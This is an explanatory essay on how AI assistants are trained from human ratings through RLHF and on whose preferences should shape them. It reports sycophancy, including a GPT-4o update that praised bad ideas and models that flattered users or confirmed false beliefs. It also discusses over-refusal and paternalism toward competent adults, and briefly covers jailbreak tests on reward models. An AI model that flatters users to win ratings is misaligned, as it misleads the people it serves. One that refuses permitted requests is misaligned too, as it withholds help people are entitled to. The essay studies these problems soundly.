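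Ben's instruction is more than evidence of what he prefers. The letter is his, so he is entitled to decide how long it is, even if a longer one would serve him better. His thumbs-up doesn't decide anything, because he gives it after the assistant has answered, and he may just be relieved that the assistant found nothing wrong. His statement of aims explains why he wants the letter, so it helps the assistant interpret everything else. If the assistant shortens the draft, leaves in the forty shops and calls the letter excellent, it will have followed his instruction and will probably get a thumbs-up, but he will look foolish in front of the councillors.

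Ben's stated aims don't always deserve priority over his other signals. A person can vote for a petrol tax and keep driving, or say he welcomes criticism and then resent it. But here the assistant can respect everything Ben has told it by shortening the letter and mentioning that the number should be four. It is less likely to do both if its developers have trained it mainly to earn the thumbs-up.

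### How comparisons become a reward

The best-known way to train a model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline, it works like this:

1. A language model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A person picks the better one, usually following the developer's guidelines.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a number that predicts people's picks.
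4. The developer adjusts the first model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

The third step needs an assumption about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that the usual one is "noisy" rationality, on which people tend to choose what they value more but sometimes slip. For two answers, A and B, it gives:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

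Here r is an answer's reward, and β measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. If β is 0 they pick at random, and if it is very large they almost never slip. Suppose that β is 1, that A flatters the writer of a letter and B corrects him, and that 73 out of 100 people pick A. The gap in reward that fits their choices is:

r_A − r_B = ln(73 / 27) ≈ 1

If B also beats a muddled answer, C, by 88 to 12, the gap between them is about 2. The gap between A and C is then about 3, so the formula predicts that A would beat C 95 per cent of the time, although nobody has compared them. The reward model learns to connect such scores with features of the text, so it can also score answers nobody has seen.

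In the fourth step, an idealised version of the training multiplies the model's original chance of giving an answer by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller τ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the model originally flattered 20 per cent of the time and corrected 80 per cent of the time. After training, it flatters about 40 per cent of the time with a τ of 1, and 93 per cent of the time with a τ of 0.25. At the lower τ, users rarely see the correction, even though more than a quarter of the raters wanted it.

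### What a comparison leaves out

The 73 people may have had different reasons. Perhaps 30 found the flattering answer clearer, 25 enjoyed the praise, and 18 believed the figure of forty shops. The reward model receives 73 identical picks and rewards whatever features tend to appear in the chosen answers, so picks from people who only wanted clarity can raise the reward for praise. Developers can reduce this problem by asking separate questions about clarity, accuracy and tone, but they then have to decide which reasons to ask about.

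Choices don't even establish that people are trying to get what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues her preferences and one who systematically acts against them. In the formula, reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Nobody thinks the raters were trying to pick the answer they liked less, but we rule that out from what we know about people, not from their picks. We need the same outside knowledge to tell whether a thumbs-up means "this helped me" or "this felt nice".

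The loss is more serious when people disagree about what is right. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about whether the council should ban offensive placards from the park. Sixty prefer an answer that defends free speech, and forty prefer one that puts people's dignity first. The same raters also split 60 to 40 over whether a letter should begin with "Dear" or "Hello". Both splits give the same reward gap of ln(60 / 40), or about 0.4.

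In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preference data make moral disagreements look like differences in taste. People who disagree about free speech can give arguments, answer objections and sometimes find a position they both accept, but a ranking contains none of that. The point resembles Elizabeth Anderson's complaint that a shop's till records a boycott and a liking for crusty bread in the same way, though the paper cites her only for other points.

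The ratings used in RLHF reward whichever answer was more popular, whether or not its arguments were better. Defenders of RLHF can fairly reply that the finished system may still discuss free speech perfectly well, because the answers themselves contain arguments and the model was trained on a great deal of moral debate before anyone rated it.

Edelman and colleagues would like developers to record more of the reasons behind people's choices. In an earlier study, three of them asked people how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted it to tell her not to, citing the Bible. When an AI interviewer asked what they were paying attention to, they mentioned her chances to talk to more experienced people she trusted, which people on the other side could easily support too. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process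 and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won. People therefore seem willing to give their reasons, although the study didn't test whether the girl would get better advice. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still mostly theoretical.

### The case against matching preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant view of alignment "preferentist". It implies that a system with one user is aligned if it satisfies that user's preferences as far as possible. They accept, citing Anderson's book, that this works for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality on one scale. Their objections apply to an assistant that helps the same person with many parts of life over several years.

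One objection is that a preference expressed in one setting may not apply in another. Raters typically answer questions such as "How well does this follow the instructions?", and a good score is weak evidence of what would be good for Ben over the next ten years.

Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system. Suppose Ben asks for help learning Italian. If the assistant gives him lessons, he finds them hard and rates his satisfaction 6 out of 10 every month. If it translates everything for him instead, he rates his satisfaction 4 in the first month, then loses interest in learning and rates it 9 in each of the next eleven.

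Lessons: 12 × 6 = 72

Translation: 4 + 11 × 9 = 103

A system that maximised his satisfaction over the year would choose translation, and would succeed partly by removing his original wish. His new preferences would be satisfied, as the fox's were once it stopped wanting the grapes.

The developer could try to prevent this by telling the system to serve the preferences Ben has today. But if he later takes up the cello for good reasons, he won't want an assistant that keeps steering him back to Italian. Asking what he would want if he were better informed helps when he has learned something, but not when he has just drifted into a new interest or deliberately changed his way of life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system needs some view about which changes are legitimate, and they admit that there is no obvious way to decide which ones are.

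Other people influence what we want. A parent's preferences depend on how her child is doing, and a woman's may depend on a custom that harms her. An assistant could model these influences in great detail and still not know which it should help strengthen, because the user's preferences result from the influences it needs to judge.

### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role. For a general assistant, they suggest starting from our idea of what makes a person good at assisting others. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending that one is plainly best. It pays attention to the values behind the user's requests, lets those values develop and doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, so it might try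 to calm a user who wants to hurt someone in anger, and refuse to help them do it.

On this account, preferences are still useful evidence. If Ben likes short letters, a good assistant learns that and writes them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that RLHF often works this way already, however its developers describe it. Raters who judge whether an answer is truthful or harmless are applying a standard, and their choices help the model learn that standard.

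"A good assistant would mention the wrong figure" can be true even when the user hates being corrected, and people can argue about whether it is. This is a problem for preferentists who reply that a standard for assistants is only another preference because it comes from what people think assistants should be like. The standard also affects how a developer should judge an assistant that gets high ratings through flattery. The assistant has improved if its aim is to get high ratings, but if its aim is to assist well, the developer has learned that the ratings are misleading. A preferentist who counts only informed preferences can also condemn the flattery, but we can't learn from a thumbs-up what Ben would think if he knew about the shops.

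However, the ideal of a good assistant is vague. A secretary who does what she is told and a family doctor who asks about your drinking are both good at helping people, but they would treat the same request differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to settle the details.

### When pleasing users fails them

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for an assistant's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that was so sycophantic that the company began to withdraw it three days later. Users had posted examples of it applauding obviously bad ideas. OpenAI had already warned against sycophancy in public guidance for its models, and The Decoder had reported in February that the company did not want ChatGPT to be "a sponge that doles out praise".

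In its published explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. We can show how that might happen with invented scores, giving the main reward a weight of 0.7 and the ratings a weight of 0.3.

| | Older reward | User ratings | Combined |
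|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 8 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Flattering answer | 7 | 9 | 7.6 |

The candid answer wins under the older reward, and the flattering one wins once the ratings count.

In a trial before the launch, people seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said something felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision. So a written rule against flattery had little effect when the training rewarded flattery, and the trial couldn't reveal the problem because it measured how much people liked the answers.

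Controlled studies have since found that people like sycophantic assistants and that using them can distort judgement. In the largest set of results on personal advice, published in *Science* in 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. If people endorsed 40 actions out of 100, for example, the models would endorse about 60. Some of the human judgements came from an internet forum where strangers judge who was in the wrong in a quarrel, and those strangers may be harsher than a friend would be.

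Three experiments in the same article don't depend on that comparison. A total of 2,405 people considered a personal conflict with the help of either a sycophantic or a more neutral AI. In one version, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives. After a single conversation, those who had used the sycophantic AI were more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

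In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar about politics in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. Participants enjoyed these chatbots more and tended to see them as unbiased, but thought chatbots that disagreed with them were highly biased.

Asking people for their ratings later, when they have seen how the advice turned out, would catch only some failures. Ben would probably withdraw his thumbs-up after a councillor corrected him in public. But someone who has become more certain that his sister was to blame for their quarrel may still be pleased with the advice a year later. The ratings would also leave out his sister, who never got her apology, because she isn't a user.

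### What developers tell their models

Developers don't rely on ratings alone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build products on its models, then instructions from users. Below these are guidelines, which a user can override without saying so. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed some swearing. OpenAI revised the document again on 18 August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the changes mainly concern teenagers, questions based on false premises, and clarity about what a model can do.

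The AI company Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's deeper goals and unstated standards as well as the immediate request. For example, if a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug, it should mention other bugs it notices, because she presumably wants the whole program to work. It doesn't have to fix them unless she asks. If she wants a fix that Claude thinks is unwise, it can say so but should then do it her way.

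| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| User's wishes | Follow them unless a higher instruction conflicts | Follow them in the light of the user's deeper goals |
| User's wellbeing | Aim at the user's benefit, not at revenue or at time spent without benefit | Give weight to long-term flourishing, and encourage only the kinds of reliance a user would endorse on reflection |
| Other people | Keep to fixed rules against serious harm | Keep to a few absolute limits, and otherwise weigh how likely and how severe the harm is |
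| Political questions | Be objective by default | Be balanced, and by default don't volunteer opinions |

Both companies therefore reject simple preference matching, and they agree about most ordinary requests. They differ more over how far a model should rely on its own judgement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue independently. Anthropic prefers to cultivate good values and judgement in its model, and uses strict rules for only a few matters.

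Edelman and colleagues criticize written principles because a phrase such as "be helpful" doesn't explain how helpfulness relates to other values. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model could help him pass by supplying them, or help him learn by refusing. This criticism is strong against a short list of slogans but weaker against documents that rank instructions and work through examples, although no document can cover every case. OpenAI also says its models don't yet fully behave as it intends.

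### Four requests

Anderson developed her contrast between market and democratic norms long before AI assistants were trained on ratings, so applying it to them is an inference from her work. Such an assistant treats its user much as a shop treats a customer. It responds to what he wants without needing his reasons, and if he is unhappy he can rate the answer poorly or go elsewhere. Anderson thinks this is a good way to supply many things, but whether it is a good way to answer a request depends on what the user is asking for.

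Suppose Ana asks an AI system for blunt answers with no bullet points. She needn't explain these preferences about style, just as she needn't tell Cleo why she wants rye bread. OpenAI similarly says its model should generally "roast" a user who asks for it, despite a default rule against abuse.

A user who asks for a gentler tone hasn't asked for less accurate answers, so developers still have to make sure that a change of style doesn't introduce errors. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to sound warmer, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were especially likely to confirm a false belief when the user sounded sad.

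**A choice risky only to the user.** Ben wants to walk alone over a mountain pass in January. He asks for a plan and says he doesn't want a lecture. The route is 24 kilometres long, he walks at about 3 kilometres an hour in snow, and there are seven hours of daylight.

24 / 3 = 8 hours

The assistant should tell Ben that he will finish in the dark, because that bears directly on what he is trying to do. It can help him plan an earlier start, a shorter route or bringing a good torch. It shouldn't hide the route from him or keep asking whether he is sure. Anthropic's constitution supports this answer, since Claude is meant to lean towards autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the person who chooses it. If Ben writes that he doesn't care whether he comes back, that changes what he is asking for, and the assistant should respond to it first.

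Few risks fall entirely on one person. Mountain rescuers may have to look for Ben, and his family would grieve if he died. But if every such effect justified a refusal, an AI system could also refuse to help anyone with a motorcycle.

**A request that harms a third party.** One of the residents who despise the minority family asks an AI system to write an anonymous letter accusing them of dealing drugs, and mentions that he made the story up. A system that aimed only to satisfy his preferences would write it and ignore the family's. Even a council that simply added up everyone's preferences would do better, because it would at least count those of the four family members.

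The assistant should refuse, however much he wants the letter. If he also has a real complaint about where the family parks, it can help him write to the council about that.

An assistant can't refuse everything that leaves somebody worse off, though. If it improves Cleo's application for a grant, another bakery may lose the money. The other bakery has no right to win the grant, whereas the family has a right not to be the target of lies. The assistant needs some standard for which harms are wrongful, and it can't get one by measuring how much its user wants something. Developers take their standards from law and ordinary morality, both of which are sometimes disputed.

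Ana asks an AI assistant whether the town should keep its park. Its earlier conversations with her show that she loves the park, so it could please her by saying yes. Rathje's experiments suggest that she would become more certain of her view and think the answer was impartial.

If Anderson is right about public goods, Ana's question is about what the town's residents owe one another, and her love of the park is only one consideration. A good assistant would give her the strongest reasons on both sides, including the reasons of people who can't walk far from a car. It would also tell her what is known about trade in towns that built car parks. If she asks for a speech in favour of the park, it can write a persuasive one without inventing evidence.

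Both developers' preference for balance fits this fairly well, but balance can also turn a disagreement back into a matter of taste. Ana learns very little if the assistant reports only that some people value green space and others value convenience. She needs to know which claims have good evidence and where an argument fails, even when that favours one side. The assistant should still leave the decision to her and the other residents, because it isn't one of them and won't have to live with the result.

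### Paternalism at scale

Many adults will object that they didn't ask for an assistant with views about their welfare. They can buy whisky without explaining themselves, and they might reasonably resent a program that asks how they are coping. Harsanyi made the same complaint about overriding people's own preferences, and it has more force here because one company can apply the same judgement to hundreds of millions of people. A patient who finds her doctor too strict can see another with different opinions, but asking an assistant again won't help a user if every copy refuses the same request.

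OpenAI similarly argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. It therefore wants a model to help with a business plan for a tobacco company without demanding an ethical justification. The principle applies even here, though tobacco harms many people besides the user. Anthropic's constitution also warns against moralising when nobody has asked, and against doubting people's ability to make informed decisions.

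Second-guessing users also goes wrong more often than we might expect. Suppose a million adults ask for a three-day fasting plan, and fasting would be dangerous for 1 per cent of them because of an illness or an eating disorder. Suppose also that the system correctly identifies 90 per cent of these people and wrongly suspects 5 per cent of everyone else.

Rightly suspected: 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000

Wrongly suspected: 990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500

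About 85 per cent of the people the system suspects are able to fast. If it refuses to help all of them, it treats 49,500 competent adults as patients. If it mentions who shouldn't fast and then gives the plan, the warning takes each of them a few seconds to read, though it may not be enough for some of the 9,000 who shouldn't fast. How intrusive the system should be therefore depends on how accurate it is and how bad the harm would be.

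The objection is much weaker against candour than against refusal. An assistant that tells Ben about the four shops hasn't overridden his choice, because he can still send the letter as it is. A developer who gives people whatever they rate highly is still influencing them. Cheng's participants were less willing to apologise afterwards, though none had asked for that change.

Users can also decide in advance how much they want the assistant to interfere. Ben could ask it always to check his figures and never to comment on his hobbies, which would give his considered aims more weight than his mood when he reads an answer. But he can't agree, on the minority family's behalf, to let the assistant help spread lies about them.

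In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI gives other businesses wide freedom to set rules for their own users, and trusts that those who restrict people too much will lose them to competitors. Hirschman called this kind of leaving "exit", and it probably protects users from assistants that nag, but is less likely to protect them from flattery. Ben will soon notice if an assistant keeps lecturing him about mountains, but he may stay for years with one that tells him his letters are excellent.

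## Whose preferences should shape an AI system that many people use?

An assistant that tells Ben his letters are excellent learned to do so partly from strangers' ratings. Developers fit one reward model to comparisons from many people, so Ana and Bev get the same assistant even if they would have rated its answers differently. Choosing how the assistant should behave is therefore like planning a park, because everyone who uses it shares the result.

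### How training merges ratings

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when developers pool ratings in this way, the usual training method ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is.

In a Borda election with three candidates, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her third. When raters compare answers in pairs, we can get the same ranking by averaging, for each answer, the shares of raters who prefer it to each of its rivals.

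Suppose 100 raters compare three answers. Sixty rank A first, B second and C third, and the other forty rank B first, C second and A third.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda's rule, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head-to-head. If the developer had never generated C, A would have won. So a developer can affect the result by choosing which answers to show people, much as the chair of the council could by choosing the order of the votes.

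Raters can also manipulate the count. If the sixty who like A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but a group of users promoting a cause might.

The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models score unfamiliar answers by their features, and developers collect new comparisons as the assistant changes. The method therefore tends to follow the Borda count, but a particular system may depart from it.

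### What the count leaves out

Suppose there are only two answers, A and B. On a common scale, sixty raters prefer A by 1 unit each, and forty prefer B by 10 units each.

Strength for A: 60 × 1 = 60

Strength for B: 40 × 10 = 400

Adding up the strengths of these preferences, as the town council did for the park, would favor B. But if raters always pick the answer they prefer, A wins by 60 picks to 40 and gets the higher reward. The picks would be the same if the forty had preferred B by only a tenth of a unit, in which case A would also have won on strength, by 60 to 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method relying only on such picks can always recover the ranking by average strength, however many picks it has.

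Raters who sometimes make mistakes reveal a little more about how strong their preferences are, because they make fewer mistakes when the preference is stronger. On the usual formula for noisy choices (with β at 1), people who prefer A by 1 unit pick it only 73 per cent of the time, while people who prefer B by 10 units pick it almost every time. With sixty of the first group and forty of the second, B wins by about 56 picks to 44. But beyond a few units, extra strength makes almost no difference, because people already pick their preferred option nearly every time. With eighty mild supporters of A and twenty strong supporters of B, A gets about 58 of every 100 picks, even though the total strength of preference still favours B by 200 to 80.

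Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college admissions assistant on ratings from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. The well-off customers slightly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, federal aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave them out. Most users get a slightly more convenient answer, but poorer students miss information they need to work out how to afford college.

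Ignoring the strength of preferences isn't always a fault, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If the forty raters were as devoted as Scanlon's monument builder and wanted every answer to praise their god, most of us wouldn't want their devotion to count for more. The students have a better claim because they need the information, and a developer can't tell need from devotion by measuring the strength of preferences more accurately.

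Developers can at least find out where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In their training data, some raters had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless, but the data didn't label which was which. They tested the models on "jailbreaks", requests designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score in 25 per cent of cases. When the researchers scored each answer by the low end of its spread, roughly as its harshest judges would, this fell to 20 per cent with one version of their method and 13 per cent with the other. The models' accuracy in judging helpfulness was about two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

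That trade-off is good when the harshest judges are objecting to real harm. But the same rule would give great influence to people who object to any mention of evolution, so a developer who uses it has to decide which objections deserve that influence.

### Who rates the answers?

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) that the ratings have often come from unrepresentative groups, including crowdworkers, technology workers and university students. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that they had aligned the model with "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" rather than with human values more broadly.

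OpenAI asked those raters to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and then combined their judgements into one score. For the dataset used in the jailbreak test, Anthropic's researchers asked about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In both cases the company chose the standards, so the raters were more like exam markers than voters. Raters who disagreed with the standards couldn't express that by rating one answer above another.

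In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers decide whose values to use. They began with four influential papers on training assistants and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them and dealt with value alignment. Starting with the most cited, they discarded those that mentioned values only in passing and kept 94. Two of the reviewers read each paper and answered a set of questions about it.

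| What the papers do | Share of papers | How often reviewers agreed on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Don't say which people's values they mean | 91% | 80% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Maximise utility in some form | 87% | 84% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Neither define nor describe "values" | 79% | 75% |
| Treat values as fixed | 53% | 51% |

The figure for fixed values is weak evidence, because the reviewers disagreed about it almost half the time. The figure for preferences is more reliable as a description of these 94 papers. But all four of the starting papers helped establish training on human preferences, so the papers that cite them probably rely on preferences more than the field as a whole does.

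The review is less clear about how many people did the rating. Smart and colleagues say that only 29 of the 94 papers gave a number, usually below 100, though one had 13,000 raters. They also say that 77 per cent of the papers with human raters didn't give a number, but the two figures can't both be right. Some of the papers used other AI models instead of people to judge the answers, often because people were too slow or expensive, so the preferences of earlier raters may now shape assistants through those models.

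### What people ask for

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale wanted to know what people would say if they didn't have to choose between two answers. They analysed 1,500 responses from PRISM, an existing survey of English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Participants had written a few sentences about how an AI system should always behave and what they didn't want to see. One researcher sorted all the responses by the values they mentioned, and a second independently sorted a tenth of them.

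Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent. Friendliness and care came next at 23 per cent, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22 per cent each. People meant different things by truth. Some wanted expert sources, some wanted all sides so that they could make up their own minds, and others wanted to be told things even if they were unpopular or politically incorrect. An assistant that cited only the expert consensus would satisfy the first group but might annoy the other two.

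People wanted opposite things on some questions. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned whether an assistant should seem human, 57 per cent were in favour, 33 per cent were against and the rest had mixed feelings. One supporter knew that an AI has no feelings but thought "a false compassion would go a long way". Of the 11 per cent who mentioned restrictions on what an assistant may say, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent rejected them, often as censorship.

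Many people also had conditional preferences. They wanted an assistant not to sound human unless asked, or to avoid abusive language by default. A rater choosing between two answers cannot express these conditions.

The percentages don't measure support the way a vote would. Responses averaged 40 words, so people wrote whatever came to mind first, and the half who didn't mention truthfulness presumably didn't oppose it. The two researchers agreed only moderately on how to classify the responses. The participants were more varied than those in most such studies, but few came from poorer countries.

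Some people's choices also differed from what they had asked for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the participants' conversations with AI models and found 12 answers that made factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that people who want the truth can reward errors, perhaps because they don't know enough to spot them.

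### Separate settings and shared rules

Some of these disagreements don't need a common answer. One person can have a warm, chatty assistant while another has one that sounds like a machine. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that developers consider more personalisation. For matters of style, this is plainly better than averaging people's tastes, which might produce an assistant that is slightly too friendly for one group and slightly too cold for another.

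Even if users can change an assistant's settings, a developer still has to choose the defaults, which many people never change. Settings also can't resolve disputes about harm to others. If a landlord turns off the rule against writing lies about his neighbours, the neighbours suffer. So someone has to decide whose views determine the defaults and the limits on what users can change.

Suppose users often ask an assistant for jokes about the minority that the family in the town belongs to. Of 100 raters, 90 find such jokes mildly funny and gain 1 unit each. The other 10 belong to the minority and lose 5 units each.

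**Counting everyone equally** favors the jokes by 90 votes to 10, or by 90 units to 50 if the developer can measure how strong the preferences are. The argument for equal weights is Harsanyi's argument from impartiality. A developer would find it hard to justify giving extra weight to its own staff or its richest customers.

However, "everyone" is difficult to define. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States. If Americans make up a third of a developer's raters, the developer would have to give each non-American rater nearly twelve times the weight of an American to match the American share of the world's population.

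American: 4 / 33.3 = 0.12

Anyone else: 96 / 66.7 = 1.44

The main objection to equal weights is that they let the majority decide how a minority is treated, and a more representative sample can make this worse. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, cite surveys in which most people reject homosexuality in countries that together have well over two billion adults. A system that represented local majorities would treat gay users there as ill or immoral, even if the sample were fair.

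**One view puts the people most affected first.** The ten raters should then decide about the jokes, because they are the ones the jokes hurt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might choose raters from the groups most exposed to a harm, or give all the weight to the strongest objection when people seriously disagree. There is also a practical reason to do this, since people who have been the target of an insult often recognise it sooner than people who haven't.

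But almost anyone can claim to be affected. The residents who despise the minority family will say they have to live next door, and they may win if the developer goes by strength of feeling. The developer needs a standard for what counts as a harm, such as Scanlon's idea of urgency, before it can work out who is harmed most.

Members of an affected group also disagree with one another. A PRISM respondent who had experienced suicidal thoughts objected to warnings and refusals, including a model's refusal to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Developers add such limits partly to protect vulnerable people. If they consult only those who want more protection, they will not hear from people whom these limits have hurt.

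**One option is to look for principles that everyone could accept.** Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer this approach, which draws on the theory of morality that Scanlon developed after his work on urgency. Developers would follow standards that the people concerned had negotiated for each use of AI, instead of trying to satisfy humanity's combined preferences. For example, writers could reasonably reject a rule that let an assistant reproduce copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy them, because it takes the writers' work without asking. Similarly, the ten raters could reject a rule that made them the butt of the jokes.

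People can often agree on a few limits without agreeing on how to rank every outcome, so the developer doesn't have to put a number on the value of each one. Where an assistant's behaviour affects few people besides its users, those who can't agree can use different assistants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect standards of this kind to suit companies and users who mostly look after their own interests, since everyone can gain from a rule that prevents conflict.

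Kazeev and Phan object that a negotiation among people with bad values may simply endorse those values. If the 1,000 residents negotiated with the family of four, they might offer it money to live somewhere else, and the family might accept because it expected to lose anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that they require a fair agreement that nobody could reasonably reject. But that answer depends mostly on what "reasonably" means, which somebody has to decide. They also accept that developers will often have to imagine what people would agree to, since billions of users can't negotiate over every rule. Developers who do this may wrongly assume that other people share their views.

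Kazeev and Phan want developers to train an AI system mainly for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and never let it sacrifice accuracy, honesty or lawfulness to satisfy a preference. It could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. It also couldn't exaggerate how well a treatment works, even if that would make a hopeful patient more likely to take it. Within these limits, developers could adapt the system to local custom and to real differences in values, such as how much weight a person gives to family when choosing a career.

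This is a good answer to flattery. We can find out how many shops the high street has lost without adding up anyone's preferences, and a rater who prefers the wrong number is mistaken. Kazeev and Phan expect critics to say that their floor reflects one culture's values. They accept that they speak from within a tradition, but reply that their standards can be checked against something outside people's preferences, as accuracy can be checked against the facts.

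Their reply is less convincing about lawfulness. They take it to mean that rules should be predictable and apply to everyone in the same way, but a cruel law can meet that test. Suppose the law where the landlord lives lets him refuse tenants because of their group, and he asks for a polite letter turning the family away. An assistant could write an accurate, honest and legal letter that does exactly what he wants. The jokes about the minority might also be allowed, since a joke needn't state a falsehood or break a law.

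Kazeev and Phan say that developers should keep separate safety limits on answers that are lawful but harmful. Such limits would rule out the letter, but they don't follow from the four standards. To forbid the letter, a developer needs a moral principle, such as that people shouldn't lose a home because others dislike their group, and must defend it against people who disagree.

So the floor can settle questions of fact, and counting everyone's preferences equally is a fair way to choose the default length of answers. For rules about harm to other people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach is the most promising, because it gives each person affected a chance to object and requires others to answer the objection. It works only if developers ask people and listen to their reasons.

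### Public consultations by developers

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution for an AI model, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the result.

Participants could therefore change the options, which the town's residents couldn't do on their survey form. They could also see what other people had proposed. But they couldn't reply to one another, so people who voted against a statement didn't have to explain why, and its author couldn't answer them. Anthropic decided how to use the results. In 2024 it said it had added a principle about disability rights from this project to the constitution it used for its public models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale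 looked for projects that involved the public in writing such principles. They found only this one, and they criticise it for including nobody outside the United States.

OpenAI has consulted people in more countries. It mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller attempt, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed answers to difficult requests. About a third lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English. The process had four main steps:

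1. Each person ranked four possible answers to a request and explained the ranking in writing. People did this for between 5 and 20 requests.
2. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, so that OpenAI could see where people disagreed with it.
3. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes.
4. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

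On average, people agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure is encouraging for OpenAI but hard to interpret. OpenAI points out that the model had learned from data about human preferences, so it might agree with people for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec.

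The researchers used the reasons participants gave. For example, one researcher read the explanations for a conversation and saw that people wanted the assistant to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automatic method had missed this, and someone who only counted rankings might have too.

However, OpenAI doesn't describe any discussion among the participants. Each person judged the answers alone, without having to weigh one principle against another. For example, OpenAI notes that people could approve of erotic writing without considering children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally dependent. At a meeting, somebody would probably have raised both concerns, and participants might then have changed their minds or suggested a rule that addressed them.

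The participants also had little power over the result. OpenAI didn't show them the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. During the internal review, staff considered risks that participants hadn't seen, such as whether a permissive rule would make it easier to manipulate people on a large scale. Such a risk may be an excellent reason to reject a proposal, but the participants never heard it, so they couldn't respond. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt a change to a rule with higher authority. The public therefore has the most influence over the defaults, which users can often change themselves, and the least over the fixed limits, which users can't change.

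OpenAI can fairly say that 1,000 people chosen for a study have no mandate to govern everyone else, and that it remains responsible for what its models do. It published the participants' responses so that other researchers could check its conclusions, and it describes the exercise as an early experiment that needs more time for deliberation.

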